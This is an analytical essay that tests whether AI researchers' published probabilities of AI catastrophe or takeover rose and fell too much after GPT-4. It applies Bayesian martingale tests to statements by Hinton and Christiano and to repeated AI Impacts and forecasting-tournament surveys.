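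| Record | Movement | Records needed for a total of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 50%, 15% | 0.2825 | 11 |
| 10%, 30%, 20% | 0.05 | 60 |
| 10%, 20%, 15% | 0.0125 | 240 |

A total movement of at least 3 limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that the test will detect a real fault. Thirty complete records that start at 50% and end near certainty have a total movement of 7 or more, but in simulations with such records the test detected the 1.2-fold overreaction only 23% of the time.

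These figures assume independent records, and people who respond to the same news don't provide them. If the excess movements of $n$ forecasters have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, their average is only as informative as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, thirty forecasters carry the information of 30/15.5, or about two. A thousand would also carry the information of about two, because the formula can never exceed $1/\rho$. Even with a correlation of only 0.1, thirty forecasters would count as about eight, and no number of them would count as more than ten.

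Augenblick and Rabin allowed for shared news in the geopolitical data by treating errors about the same event as correlated. They could draw a conclusion because they had 291 events, but AI catastrophe is only one. If eleven researchers all moved from 10% to 50% and then down to 15% because of GPT-4, they would satisfy the rule of 3, but at a correlation of 0.5 they would count as fewer than two independent cases. Adding researchers wouldn't solve this. An onlooker would need estimates that span many separate pieces of news, or the same people's forecasts on many different questions.

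It is even harder to show that someone moved too little. No single record of very small movements can count against a Bayesian at the usual standard, because some coherent set of expectations makes that record likely. Suppose you give a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100, spread evenly over the years, and expect no warning before it happens. There is then a 90% chance that your estimate shrinks to zero in tiny yearly steps, with a total movement of about 0.0001. Almost all of your expected movement of 0.09 comes from the cases where catastrophe happens and your estimate jumps to 100%. So a researcher who has hardly changed her estimate since 2023 may have ignored a lot of evidence, or she may never have expected useful evidence this early.

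Expected dates are harder to judge than probabilities, because whether a ten-year shift is large depends on how unsure the person was. Augenblick and Rabin prove that the sum of the squared changes in an expected value should equal, on average, the drop in its variance. If a researcher's forecast for advanced AI has a standard deviation of ten years, her squared shifts should add up to no more than 100 on average. One shift of ten years would reach that total, and so would four shifts of five years. Someone who gives an expected year without a range can move it any number of times without failing the test.

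### Noise that looks like a change of mind

All of these tests treat the number a person states as her credence. But that number can change from day to day with her mood, or with which part of the evidence she has in mind, while her considered view stays the same. Carlsmith raises this possibility in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023).

Suppose such moods shift a researcher's answers by random amounts with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, while her underlying view stays the same. Each step then adds an average of 2 × 0.05², or 0.005, to her movement. Two steps add 0.01, almost as much as all the movement in the record of 10%, 20% and 15%. With enough modest records like this, the total could reach 3 mostly because of changes in mood.

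Noise does more harm to the other tests. An unusually high answer produces a rise before it and a fall after it, so moods alone make the product of successive changes average −0.0025. The product in the record of 10%, 20% and 15% is only −0.005. In the regression, if people's underlying views differ with a standard deviation of 10 points, the same noise gives a slope of

$$-\frac{0.05^2}{0.10^2+0.05^2} = -0.2$$

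Someone whose 2023 estimate was 20 points above the group's average would appear to fall by 4 points relative to the others, even though nobody had changed their mind. This effect, called *regression to the mean*, pushes the slope below zero, so it can look like recovery from an overreaction but not like the entrenchment that He and colleagues found.

Rounding can add false movement too. If a researcher's credence goes from 14% to 16% and back, and she rounds to the nearest ten, she will report 10%, 20% and 10%. Her stated movement is 25 times her real movement. Rounding can also hide a change, since she would report 10% whether her credence was 6% or 14%. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, rounding to the nearest 5% usually had a small effect that could go in either direction, but their simulated forecasters received frequent, strong evidence. Rounding matters more when people change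 their views by only a few points over several years.

Augenblick and Rabin argue that large random swings in what a person really believes depart from Bayesian reasoning, so a test ought to detect them. That is reasonable if the goal is to find out whether people are good Bayesians. But if a researcher's estimate has always swung by 10 points, it would have swung in 2023 whether or not she misjudged GPT-4.

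The false reversals are largest when an observer chooses cases because they jumped. If 100 researchers with steady views and the same 5-point noise are each asked twice, about eight will appear to rise by 10 points or more by chance alone. On average, half of each rise comes from an unusually low first answer and half from an unusually high second one, so their next answers will drop by half the jump. If the researchers' views also change, by amounts averaging zero with a standard deviation of 10 points, only about a sixth of a jump will disappear this way. A 20-point jump would still be followed by an average fall of more than 3 points, even if nobody had overreacted to GPT-4.

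An observer can avoid much of this by using one estimate to choose people and a later one as the starting point for measuring change. Suppose a researcher said 10% in 2022, 30% in May 2023 and 25% that November. The observer could include her because of the May estimate but measure her later change from the November one. Her mood in November probably had little to do with her mood in May, so an unusually anxious day in May would no longer produce an apparent fall. This method needs at least four estimates from her, including one after November, all for the same event and end date.

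## Individual estimates since 2023 and the scarcity of restatements

Few of the people whose worries made news in 2023 have since given even two comparable estimates. Several have given many numbers, but usually in answer to different questions.

### What counts as a restatement

A later estimate is a usable restatement only if the same person gives it for the same event, time limit and conditions. If someone said "within ten years" in 2023, an interviewer in 2026 should ask for the probability that the event happens by 2033.

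The later estimate also has to be the same kind of number as the earlier one. Many people distinguish between what they conclude from their own reading of the evidence and what they believe after allowing for colleagues who disagree. Conservation of expected evidence applies to the second. Suppose a researcher arrives at 50% from her own reading, but settles on 20% after allowing for colleagues she respects who say 5%. Once the outcome is known, her own reading will be either 100% or zero, and she thinks there is a 20% chance that it will be 100%. She should therefore expect it to fall by 30 points on average, even though nobody has made a mistake.

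Estimates of two different events can still be compared if one event includes the other. If a researcher said in 2023 that the chance of any kind of AI catastrophe was 10%, and now says 10% for extinction alone, her estimate for any kind of catastrophe must be at least 10%, so it hasn't fallen. But if she now says 5% for extinction, her estimate for any kind of catastrophe could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

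| Person | View in 2023 | Later view | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | About 10% for catastrophic consequences, no end date | December 2024: 10–20% for extinction within thirty years | Partly: narrower event, new time limit |
| Geoffrey Hinton | The same | September 2026: 10% "not unreasonable" for extinction within ten years | Partly: narrower event, short time limit |
| Paul Christiano | 22% for AI takeover, no end date | September 2026: 15% for irreversible loss of control within three years | Partly: similar event, new time limit |
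| Paul Christiano | About 50% for takeover if nobody tries to prevent it | November 2026: 50% for disaster if developers go as fast as they can | Partly: similar event and condition |
| Yoshua Bengio | July: 20% that AI "turns out catastrophic" | No matching figure | No |
| Yann LeCun | AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous" | 2026: less likely than nuclear holocaust | No: words only |

None of these pairs meets every condition, and all four partial matches come from two men.

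### Hinton's 10%

Hinton's 2023 figure is hard to pin down. His widely reported remarks on leaving Google contained no probability. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), dates his first figure to that year and gives it as about a 10% chance of catastrophic consequences for humanity, but doesn't name the interview. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes a narrower version, without a date, in which he would tell governments that there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years.

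In April 2024, at a question-and-answer session that Bensinger and colleagues cite, he gave two estimates in one answer. He said "I actually think the risk is more than 50%", but added that he didn't usually say so because other people thought it was less, and that a plausible figure allowing for "the opinions of everybody I know" was 10 to 20%. His wording fits two readings. He may really defer to his colleagues, in which case his credence is 10 to 20%, or he may give that range only to avoid sounding extreme, in which case his credence is above 50%.

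Hinton's figures, listed by date, are about 10% in 2023, more than 50% in April 2024 and 10 to 20% that December. They look like the invented record of 10%, 50% and 15%, in which alarm rises and then subsides, but the peak appears only because the April figure is a different kind of number from the other two. A June 2024 headline from BNN Bloomberg (2024) adds to the confusion by reporting that Hinton gave a 50-50 chance that AI outsmarts humanity, which is a different event.

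The Guardian's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024) reported Hinton's December estimate, a 10 to 20% chance of extinction within three decades, as an increase. Hinton was less definite in the BBC Radio 4 conversation itself. Asked whether anything had changed since his earlier estimate of one in ten, he answered, "Not really, 10% to 20%." When the guest editor, the former chancellor Sajid Javid, joked that he was going up, Hinton replied, "If anything." He had already given the same range in April, so the headline isn't evidence of any change in the eight months between.

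On 9 September 2026 the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Geoffrey Hinton whether AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade. "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me," he answered, adding that nobody really knew how to give a sensible estimate. The English wording comes from The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026), which also describes him as endorsing a probability of over 10%, which is more than he said. He was judging the interviewer's figure, and he might have named a different one if she had asked for his own.

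Even so, 10% within ten years is a bigger claim than 10% within thirty. If Hinton had spread his December 2024 range evenly over three decades, the part falling in any one decade would have been

$$1 - 0.9^{1/3} \approx 3.5\% \quad\text{to}\quad 1 - 0.8^{1/3} \approx 7.2\%$$

Hinton's ten-year estimate of 10% is between 1.4 and 2.9 times as large as his earlier estimate implies for ten years. A reader who noticed only that he was still saying 10% would miss this rise.

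The estimate may have risen because he now expects advanced AI sooner, not because he thinks it is more dangerous. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) reports that in the same interview he said he used to think in terms of 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less. The article takes this as the period in which disaster might strike, but he may have meant the time until AI is smarter than people, since he has also described his old forecast for that as 30 to 50 years. Suppose he has always thought that such AI would carry a 15% risk of extinction soon after it arrived. If in 2024 he gave it a 40% chance of arriving within ten years, and he now gives it a two-in-three chance, his ten-year estimate of extinction risk has risen from 6% to 10%. His thirty-year estimate would hardly have changed if he was nearly sure both times that such AI would arrive within thirty years.

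Hinton's familiar range of 10 to 20% appeared both before and after the BBC interview. He gave it to CNN in August, as Scribner reported, and October coverage of his Guardian interview gave the same range for the coming decades. These figures are compatible with September's. Someone who puts the risk at 10% for the next decade and 15% for the next three decades is assigning about 5% to the second and third, which makes sense if the danger peaks when machines overtake people.

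Hinton's estimates show no sign of the decline we would expect if he had only been briefly frightened in 2023. If he really puts extinction within a decade at 10%, his estimate for catastrophe in general can't be below the 10% of 2023. This is weak evidence against a short-lived overreaction, at least in his case, because there was plenty of new and alarming news. In October he said that a few years earlier people had dismissed the idea of rogue AI agents learning to talk to each other as science fiction, and that "it's all happened".

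### Christiano's several numbers

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group, and helped invent a standard method of training chatbots on human feedback. In 2023 he published an unusually detailed list of estimates because people had misread a few numbers he gave on a podcast. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, with 15% from AI built by humans and 7% from later AI built by AI. He gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity would have irreversibly messed up its future in the same period. A journalist could truthfully have reported any of these figures as his probability of doom.

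He also warned that his answers varied from day to day, normally without new evidence. He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. A later answer of 35% or 60% to the broadest question would therefore not show that he had changed his mind.

Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quoted his announcement that there was now a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". In a footnote to the announcement, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He called these "all-things-considered" estimates, so conservation of expected evidence applies to them. They are estimates of loss of control, not of extinction as Chivers's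 headline might suggest. He wrote that most people could die if it happened, and in 2023 he had thought that about half of takeovers would kill most people.

It is hard to say whether 15% within three years is a rise from 22% with no end date. If his total hasn't changed, he must now expect about two-thirds of all takeover risk to fall before September 2029. That is a large share, but he also thinks superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost everything, could come very soon. By his own account, his near-term estimate has clearly gone up. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November that a hypothetical risk "at some point in the future" had become a severe one over the next 6 to 12 months.

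In the same interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said the risk of takeover was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported this as an estimate of about 10%. Someone whose estimate was still 4%, the figure in September's footnote, might have given the same answer, because 4% is proportionally closer to 10% (2.5 times as large) than to 1% (a quarter as large). Comparing the reported 10% with the footnote would therefore suggest a rise over ten weeks that may not have happened.

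If his estimate did rise to 10%, that would not indicate a fault, because in September he should have given such a rise up to a 40% chance. He attributed his growing concern, Constantin reported, partly to the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month, and that pace could well have surprised him.

Perhaps the closest match between Christiano's views in 2023 and 2026 is a conditional estimate. In the discussion below his 2023 list, he put the chance of takeover by AI that humans build at about 50% if nobody tried to avoid it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarised Christiano's current view as a 50% chance of a disastrous end if developers press ahead as fast as they can. If the two estimates are equivalent, Christiano thinks unrestrained development is about as dangerous as he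 did before, and his near-term figures rose mainly because he expects the technology sooner.

The two conditions may not be equivalent. Companies going as fast as they can would probably still make some effort to keep control of their models, which would make the 2026 figure of 50% the more pessimistic of the two. Christiano acknowledged in 2023 that the "no effort" condition was seriously ambiguous. The 2026 figure is also another writer's paraphrase.

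### Figures without a partner

Bengio seems not to have restated his July 2023 estimate of 20%. Since his reasoning started from the chance of human-level AI within a decade, a proper restatement would give his present estimate of catastrophe by about mid-2033. In October 2026, according to *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026), he and Hinton joined about 400 scientists in asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack. Bengio is evidently still worried, but his signature doesn't reveal his estimate, just as it didn't on the 2023 extinction statement.

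Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted on X that AI could kill all humans, and that he personally thought it was ">10% within the next decade". This figure set off the arguments of autumn 2026. He named an event and a time limit, so a later estimate from him could be compared with this one. By itself, the figure is no evidence of whether or how anyone's estimate changed after 2023. It is also only a lower bound, so it would remain true if his credence went from 11% to 40%.

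Other writers soon misreported Hubinger's estimate. 凤凰网 attributed it to Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had just resigned with a warning of his own. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, correctly identified and quoted the post, but then described the estimate as a chance that AI will destroy us by 2030, which shortens the decade to about four years. Anyone compiling a record from press reports could easily get the person or the end date wrong.

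Lists of famous people's estimates are worse still, because they often have no dates. Scribner and Shendruk both give 10 to 25% for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, without saying when he gave that estimate. For Elon Musk, one gives around 20% and the other 10 to 30%. If two lists compiled years apart both give 10 to 25% for Amodei, he may have reconsidered and reached the same answer, or the second list may have copied the first.

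### Who restates, and when

People mostly give new estimates when something prompts them, and a quiet quarter at an AI company doesn't lead anyone to ask for one. Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's post came on 8 September 2026, and Hinton's BBC interview and Christiano's footnote followed the next day. Later that month Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong, and Hinton's October interview covered this remark.

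Asking for new estimates at alarming moments distorts the average if researchers are never asked in the cases where nothing frightening happened. Suppose instead that an interviewer asked every researcher for a new estimate after the first frightening incident, or at the end of 2026 if there had been none. This stopping rule uses only what people know at the time, so if the researchers are coherent, their expected answer still equals their original estimate.

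The same thing happens among people who see the same news. A researcher who decides she was too worried in 2023 may move on to other work and stop discussing the subject, and no editor will notice her silence. Suppose fifty researchers all put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 20% in 2023. By 2026, some have lowered their estimates to 10% and the others have raised theirs to 30%. Of those who raised their estimates, 80% say so publicly, compared with only 20% of those who lowered them.

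| What the fifty did | True average in 2026 | Who gives a new figure | Average of the new figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 fell, 25 rose | 20% | 5 who fell, 20 who rose | 26% |
| 40 fell, 10 rose | 14% | 8 who fell, 8 who rose | 20% |

In the first row, the researchers' average hasn't moved, but the public record shows a rise of 6 points, which could be mistaken for a late correction. In the second, four out of five researchers have become less worried, but the public record shows no change. An observer who knew the two restatement rates could correct the second record by giving each recorded fall a weight of 5 and each recorded rise a weight of 1.25, but nobody knows these rates for real AI researchers.

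The bias could run the other way, since a prominent person who retracted their warnings about AI would certainly make news. Coxon, who worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound reasonable in the press, but that he heard the same people express fear in private. If he is right, some of the unpublished changes in estimates are increases.

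People who do answer have reasons to repeat an earlier number. Interviewers often introduce Hinton with his 10 to 20%, and confirming it takes less explaining than replacing it. He used that range in April 2024 and again in August 2026, though he seems to have shortened his time frame considerably in between. The range is also wide enough that his credence could double from 10% to 20%, or fall by half, without leaving it. Amodei's range allows a change by a factor of two and a half, and the ">0%" that Shendruk lists for Sam Altman covers any estimate above zero.

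Estimates near 100% have little room to rise. Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher, has given 99.99%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky more than 95%. If someone at 99% is coherent, she assigns a 99% chance to ending one point higher and a 1% chance to ending 99 points lower, so her estimates will probably barely change for a long time. Including people like her in an average makes a general rise look smaller than it is. Odds would show the change better, since going from 99% to 99.9% makes the odds of catastrophe about ten times as high.

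LeCun, at the other end, mostly avoids numbers. He considers any such estimate a wild guess and will say only that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. If people who think the danger is small tend to answer in words, a researcher whose worry shrinks enough may stop giving numbers just when the drop in her estimate would be most informative.

### Are the numbers credences at all?

Some critics would say that none of this matters because the estimates have no basis. Huang called Hinton's figure "not grounded on science". Shendruk describes such estimates as "a hunch with a percent sign", and argues that, unlike the odds of dying in a plane crash, they aren't based on past cases. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that when an alignment scientist says "10%", the public takes it as an expert measurement, though no data or model produced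 it.

All of this may be true, and it may be a good reason not to announce such numbers to people who will misunderstand them, but the theorem still applies to them. Gold calls them "subjective credences built mostly from priors and judgment", and conservation of expected evidence is a rule about subjective credences. The homeowner didn't need statistics on leaking roofs for her two possible posteriors to average 30%. Someone whose estimate comes from a hunch should still not expect it to be higher next year.

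Tim Harford, an economist who writes about statistics, raises a more damaging objection in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026). He points out that people make predictions for many reasons, such as to make conversation, get attention or build a reputation, and sometimes they aren't trying to foresee anything. If Hinton's 10% is just a way of saying "take this seriously", then it isn't a credence, and there is no reason to expect it to behave like one.

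Hinton's public estimate probably reflects a credence, but only loosely, and a change of a few points in it would mean very little. He told the Guardian that he was not predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would board a bus that had a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison would work just as well with 5% or 20%. But he doesn't treat the number as completely arbitrary, since he told the BBC that it would be foolish to say the chance was only 1%.

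Christiano's numbers are harder to dismiss. He, too, denies having a model that produces "precise or stable estimates", and calls his figures a way of stating subjective beliefs. But they are more detailed than they would need to be if he only wanted attention. In 2023 he divided takeover into two routes whose probabilities add up to his total, and he separated deaths caused by takeover from deaths with other causes. In 2026 he gave a risk of 4% over one year and 15% over three. A steady 4% a year would come to 11.5% over three years, so he apparently expects the risk to rise to nearly 6% in each of the later two years. This detail suggests that he is reporting what he believes, though it doesn't make his estimates accurate.

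If Harford is right about most of the others, their numbers are not credences. A later fall in their figures would then show that they had begun to talk differently, perhaps because of a new job or audience, and we would not learn whether they had overreacted to GPT-4. Likewise, the original rise would show that scientists started sounding more alarmed in 2023, but we would not know whether their beliefs moved by as much. A critic who thinks the numbers are meaningless therefore can't cite a later fall as proof that the fear was exaggerated, nor can a worried researcher cite a later rise as vindication.

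Many stated estimates are probably real credences adjusted for the audience. If the adjustment stayed the same from year to year, changes in the public figure would still roughly follow changes in belief. A person's forecasts of smaller events would help show how much of their stated estimate reflects belief. Harford describes a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI causing disasters of many sizes, beginning with the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People would survive disasters of that size and could check the forecasts. If Hinton, Bengio and Christiano had each given a few dozen dated estimates for such events in 2023, an observer could now check whether their percentages were informative, and would have many more changes of mind to examine than their statements about the end of the world provide.

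## Repeated surveys and forecasting panels

Journalists choose whom to quote, but a survey can reach people who never speak to the press. The best group data on the 2023 rise come from surveys of AI researchers by Katja Grace and her research group, AI Impacts. The group's *FAQ* describes the method. AI Impacts writes to every researcher it can reach who has recently published at leading AI venues, pays people to answer, and doesn't mention risk in the invitation. Two of the surveys happened to fall on either side of the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. One closed on 3 August 2022, almost four months before ChatGPT came out, and the next ran from 5 to 24 October 2023, seven months after GPT-4.

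### AI researchers before and after ChatGPT

Grace and colleagues put several versions of the risk question to randomly chosen groups of respondents. The table lists the number of respondents, the mean and the median for each version.

| Outcome | Summer 2022 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run result, assuming human-level machines exist | 559; mean 14%; median 5% | 2,704; mean 9%; median 5% |
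| Extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI advances | 149; mean 15.7%; median 5% | 1,321; mean 16.2%; median 5% |
| The same, from human inability to control advanced AI | 162; mean 20.5%; median 10% | 661; mean 19.4%; median 10% |
| The same, from future AI advances within 100 years | – | 655; mean 14.4%; median 5% |

None of these rows shows a clear rise, though the 2022 groups were small enough that sampling error could hide a modest rise. The mean estimate for extinction from AI advances could plausibly have fallen by up to 3 points or risen by up to 4. If opinion moved by the same amount on the question about losing control, the two results together make an average rise of more than about 3 points unlikely. The rise would have been larger than that if the profession had changed its estimates as much as Bengio or Hinton did.

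A small minority of researchers could still have raised their estimates. If one researcher in thirty had gone from 5% to 20% after GPT-4, the mean would have risen by half a percentage point. The first extinction question shows a rise of that size, which is far too small to distinguish from chance. The surveys are therefore compatible with dozens of researchers having changed their minds, but they are evidence against the idea that the famous converts were representative of a general shift.

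Most of the people who answered the 2023 survey had not answered in 2022, and the published figures compare the two groups as wholes rather than matching individual respondents. The 2022 survey covered two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, while the 2023 survey covered six venues. The wider coverage matters less than it might, because Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents from NeurIPS and ICML, 58% of the total, had very similar opinions to the full sample.

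The fall from 14% to 9% in the top row is too large to be sampling error. Dropout explains at most part of it. About a quarter of those who began the 2022 survey never answered this question, compared with 3% in 2023, but even if all of them would have answered zero, the 2022 mean would have been 10.6%. Growing optimism is not a good explanation either, because the average probability of "extremely good" outcomes also fell. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, and the 2023 averages were lower for the two extremes and higher for the three in between combined.

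The same row shows how little the median can reveal. The share of respondents giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, yet the median was 5% both times. In 2022 it would have taken only another 2% or so of the respondents to push the median up to about 10%, and headlines would then have reported that researchers' fears had halved after GPT-4. People like round numbers, and a median that rests on one of them can stay put while many answers change. (A group's median can also drift when nobody has made a mistake, as the example of the three researchers showed.)

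The wording of a question made more difference than the year. In 2023 the mean for extinction or disempowerment was 16.2%, but the mean for an extremely bad outcome was 9%, even though that outcome included extinction and respondents had to assume that human-level machines would exist. If each person's answers were consistent, the means would be too. Some respondents may not regard permanent disempowerment as extremely bad, but it is more likely that people give a higher figure when asked about extinction by itself than when it is one of five outcomes they must estimate.

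There are signs of growing concern since 2016, but mostly from before ChatGPT. The share of researchers who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority was 49% in 2016, 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. The median chance of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022, then stayed there. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2019 survey by another team, in which 524 researchers gave a median of 2% for extremely bad outcomes. The estimate for extremely bad outcomes had more than doubled from that figure by the summer of 2022, but was unchanged from 2016.

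### A flat median beside shorter timelines

The same researchers did change their estimates of timing. In 2022 they gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2060. In 2023 that date was 2047, 13 years earlier, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. When Grace and colleagues asked about the automation of every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, the date moved from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in the 2023 survey.

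These dates also depend on how the question is worded. Respondents who named a year for a given probability put human-level machines 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for a given year put them 34 years away. But both surveys gave the two methods equal weight, so the choice of method can't explain the 13-year shift between the surveys.

Researchers expected such machines much sooner but were no more worried about them, which is consistent with how the questions were worded. The question about extremely bad outcomes was conditional on the machines existing at some point, so a change in the expected date did not directly affect it. The extinction questions asked in both years had no time limit, and moving an event from 2060 to 2047 hardly changes the chance that it ever happens. The steady answers mean that the median researcher's view of the danger from advanced AI changed little.

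Expecting advanced AI sooner should have slightly raised estimates of catastrophe by a near date. If a researcher put the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI at 5% once it arrived, and raised her estimate of the chance that it would arrive by 2047 from, say, 40% to the survey's 50%, her estimate of catastrophe by that date would have risen from 2% to 2.5%. The 2022 survey had no extinction question with a time limit, so nobody can check whether researchers made this adjustment.

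The pattern is roughly what one would expect if GPT-4 was strong evidence about timing and weak evidence about control. Hinton, unlike the profession, changed his mind about both the date and the nature of the machines. But anyone who thinks early arrival is more dangerous, because it leaves less time to prepare, should have raised their estimate above 5% unless they also had reassuring news of about equal weight.

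The two surveys may also agree because many respondents had no settled view to revise. Only 10.3% said they had thought extensively about the social impact of machines smarter than people. AI Impacts reports that those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little" also gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. The group offers this as evidence that worried people did not distort the result by answering in greater numbers, and it is convincing on that point. But it also means the 5% partly reflects the answers of people who had discussed the matter a few times at most. Different people making up numbers on the spot in 2022 and 2023 could give the same answer without considering GPT-4.

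AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024. Grace wrote in July 2025 that the results "should be out soon", in a reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024* (AlexChalk, 2025). The results do not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The published series therefore stops seven months after GPT-4's release, and it can't show whether AI researchers' estimates later rose, fell or stayed the same.

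More recent surveys have asked about other things. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. In October 2023, when Grace and colleagues asked what pace of progress would make people most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower one. The two figures suggest that researchers have become more worried, but not necessarily that they think catastrophe is more likely. A researcher whose estimate stays at 5% can come to favour slowing down because she expects the danger sooner or has lost faith in the companies. The two surveys also asked different questions, probably of different people.

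The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI* reports that more than 4,000 researchers answered the open question "What worries you most about AI?", and concludes that existential danger is not the main worry for most of them. This is compatible with a median estimate of 5%, because someone who gives extinction a one-in-twenty chance may well worry most about disinformation, which she can already see.

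### People who work on AI risk

People who study the dangers of AI for a living give much higher numbers, and two similar surveys, one from before 2023 and one from after, might show how those numbers changed. In 2021 a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff are unusually pessimistic, sent two questions to people working on long-term AI issues at places such as OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI itself, and 44 answered. In February 2026, 59 people attending the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field, agreed to publish their answers to a similar survey.

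In 2021, respondents estimated how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been. The median was 20% when the cause was too little technical research on AI safety. When the cause was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted, the median was 30% and the mean 40%. In 2026, respondents estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100", and the median was 25% with a mean of 34%. The 2026 median is 5 points higher than the median for the first 2021 question and 5 points lower than the median for the second.

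The events are too different for either comparison. The 2021 questions had no time limit, and they covered futures in which people survive but waste most of their potential. The 2026 question had an end date and didn't mention AI. One respondent was thinking of a nuclear war following the collapse of civilisation. Others disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One would not count a future in which AI was in charge but human preferences still had a major influence, while another doubted that most people control their lives now.

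Who responds to a survey affects the results just as much. Of the 27 people in the 2021 survey who named their employer, five worked at MIRI, and MIRI staff gave a mean of 80% on the second question. Excluding those five lowers the overall mean from 40% to about 35% for the remaining 39 respondents. A different team surveyed 75 people at around the same time, including staff at several of the same organisations, and only one of the 43 who named an employer worked at MIRI. In that survey, the median chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10% and the mean was 23%, even though the question also covered deliberate misuse, which should have raised the answers. The question's format may have lowered them, since it offered fourteen choices below 10% and only two above 90%.

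Two surveys of roughly the same community, taken within about a year of each other and before ChatGPT existed, had medians of 30% and 10%. Any change between 2021 and 2026 would have to be larger than that gap to show up in figures like these.

Even with identical wording, surveys of this community would be a poor way to detect drift. People join it because they have become worried, and those who stop worrying tend to find other work. Its average could stay at 25% for decades even if everyone who passed through it revised their estimates sensibly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme case of the same selection in an audience at Harvard. Before the event, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5% on almost the same extinction question that AI researchers had answered with a mean of 16.2%. The study attributes the difference partly to who chose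 to attend, and also mentions small changes in wording, the use of answer ranges instead of exact numbers, and the two years of AI progress in between.

In the summit survey, attendees who expected human-level AI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25. Differences in timelines would then account for about 6% of the variation in those estimates, so most of the disagreement among these attendees is about something else.

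### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament had a cleaner design. Its 169 participants (89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various risks) worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could earn prizes. They stopped revising their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The tournament defined catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people being left. Hadshar gives these medians for the risk from AI.

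| Event and forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The tournament would be one of the best starting points for testing the 2023 rise, because its events and end dates are exact and the organisers know who gave which answer. They would only have to put the same questions to the same people, but no such repeat seems to have been published. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI, and its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives estimates of 20% for the worried side and 0.12% for the sceptics. Those estimates can't serve as a repeat of the tournament, because the organisers picked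 the participants for their disagreement.

A repeat would also need the same incentives. For questions about dates after 2030, the tournament rewarded people for predicting other forecasters' answers, since nobody could wait for the outcome. In both groups, the people who predicted those answers best gave lower estimates of the risk. Someone who had spent months thinking about other people's forecasts might give a different number in a later ten-minute survey without having learned anything about AI.

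The Forecasting Research Institute has scored the tournament's short-range forecasts. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with what participants expected. Four of those 38 questions concerned AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the result that occurred.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
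|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

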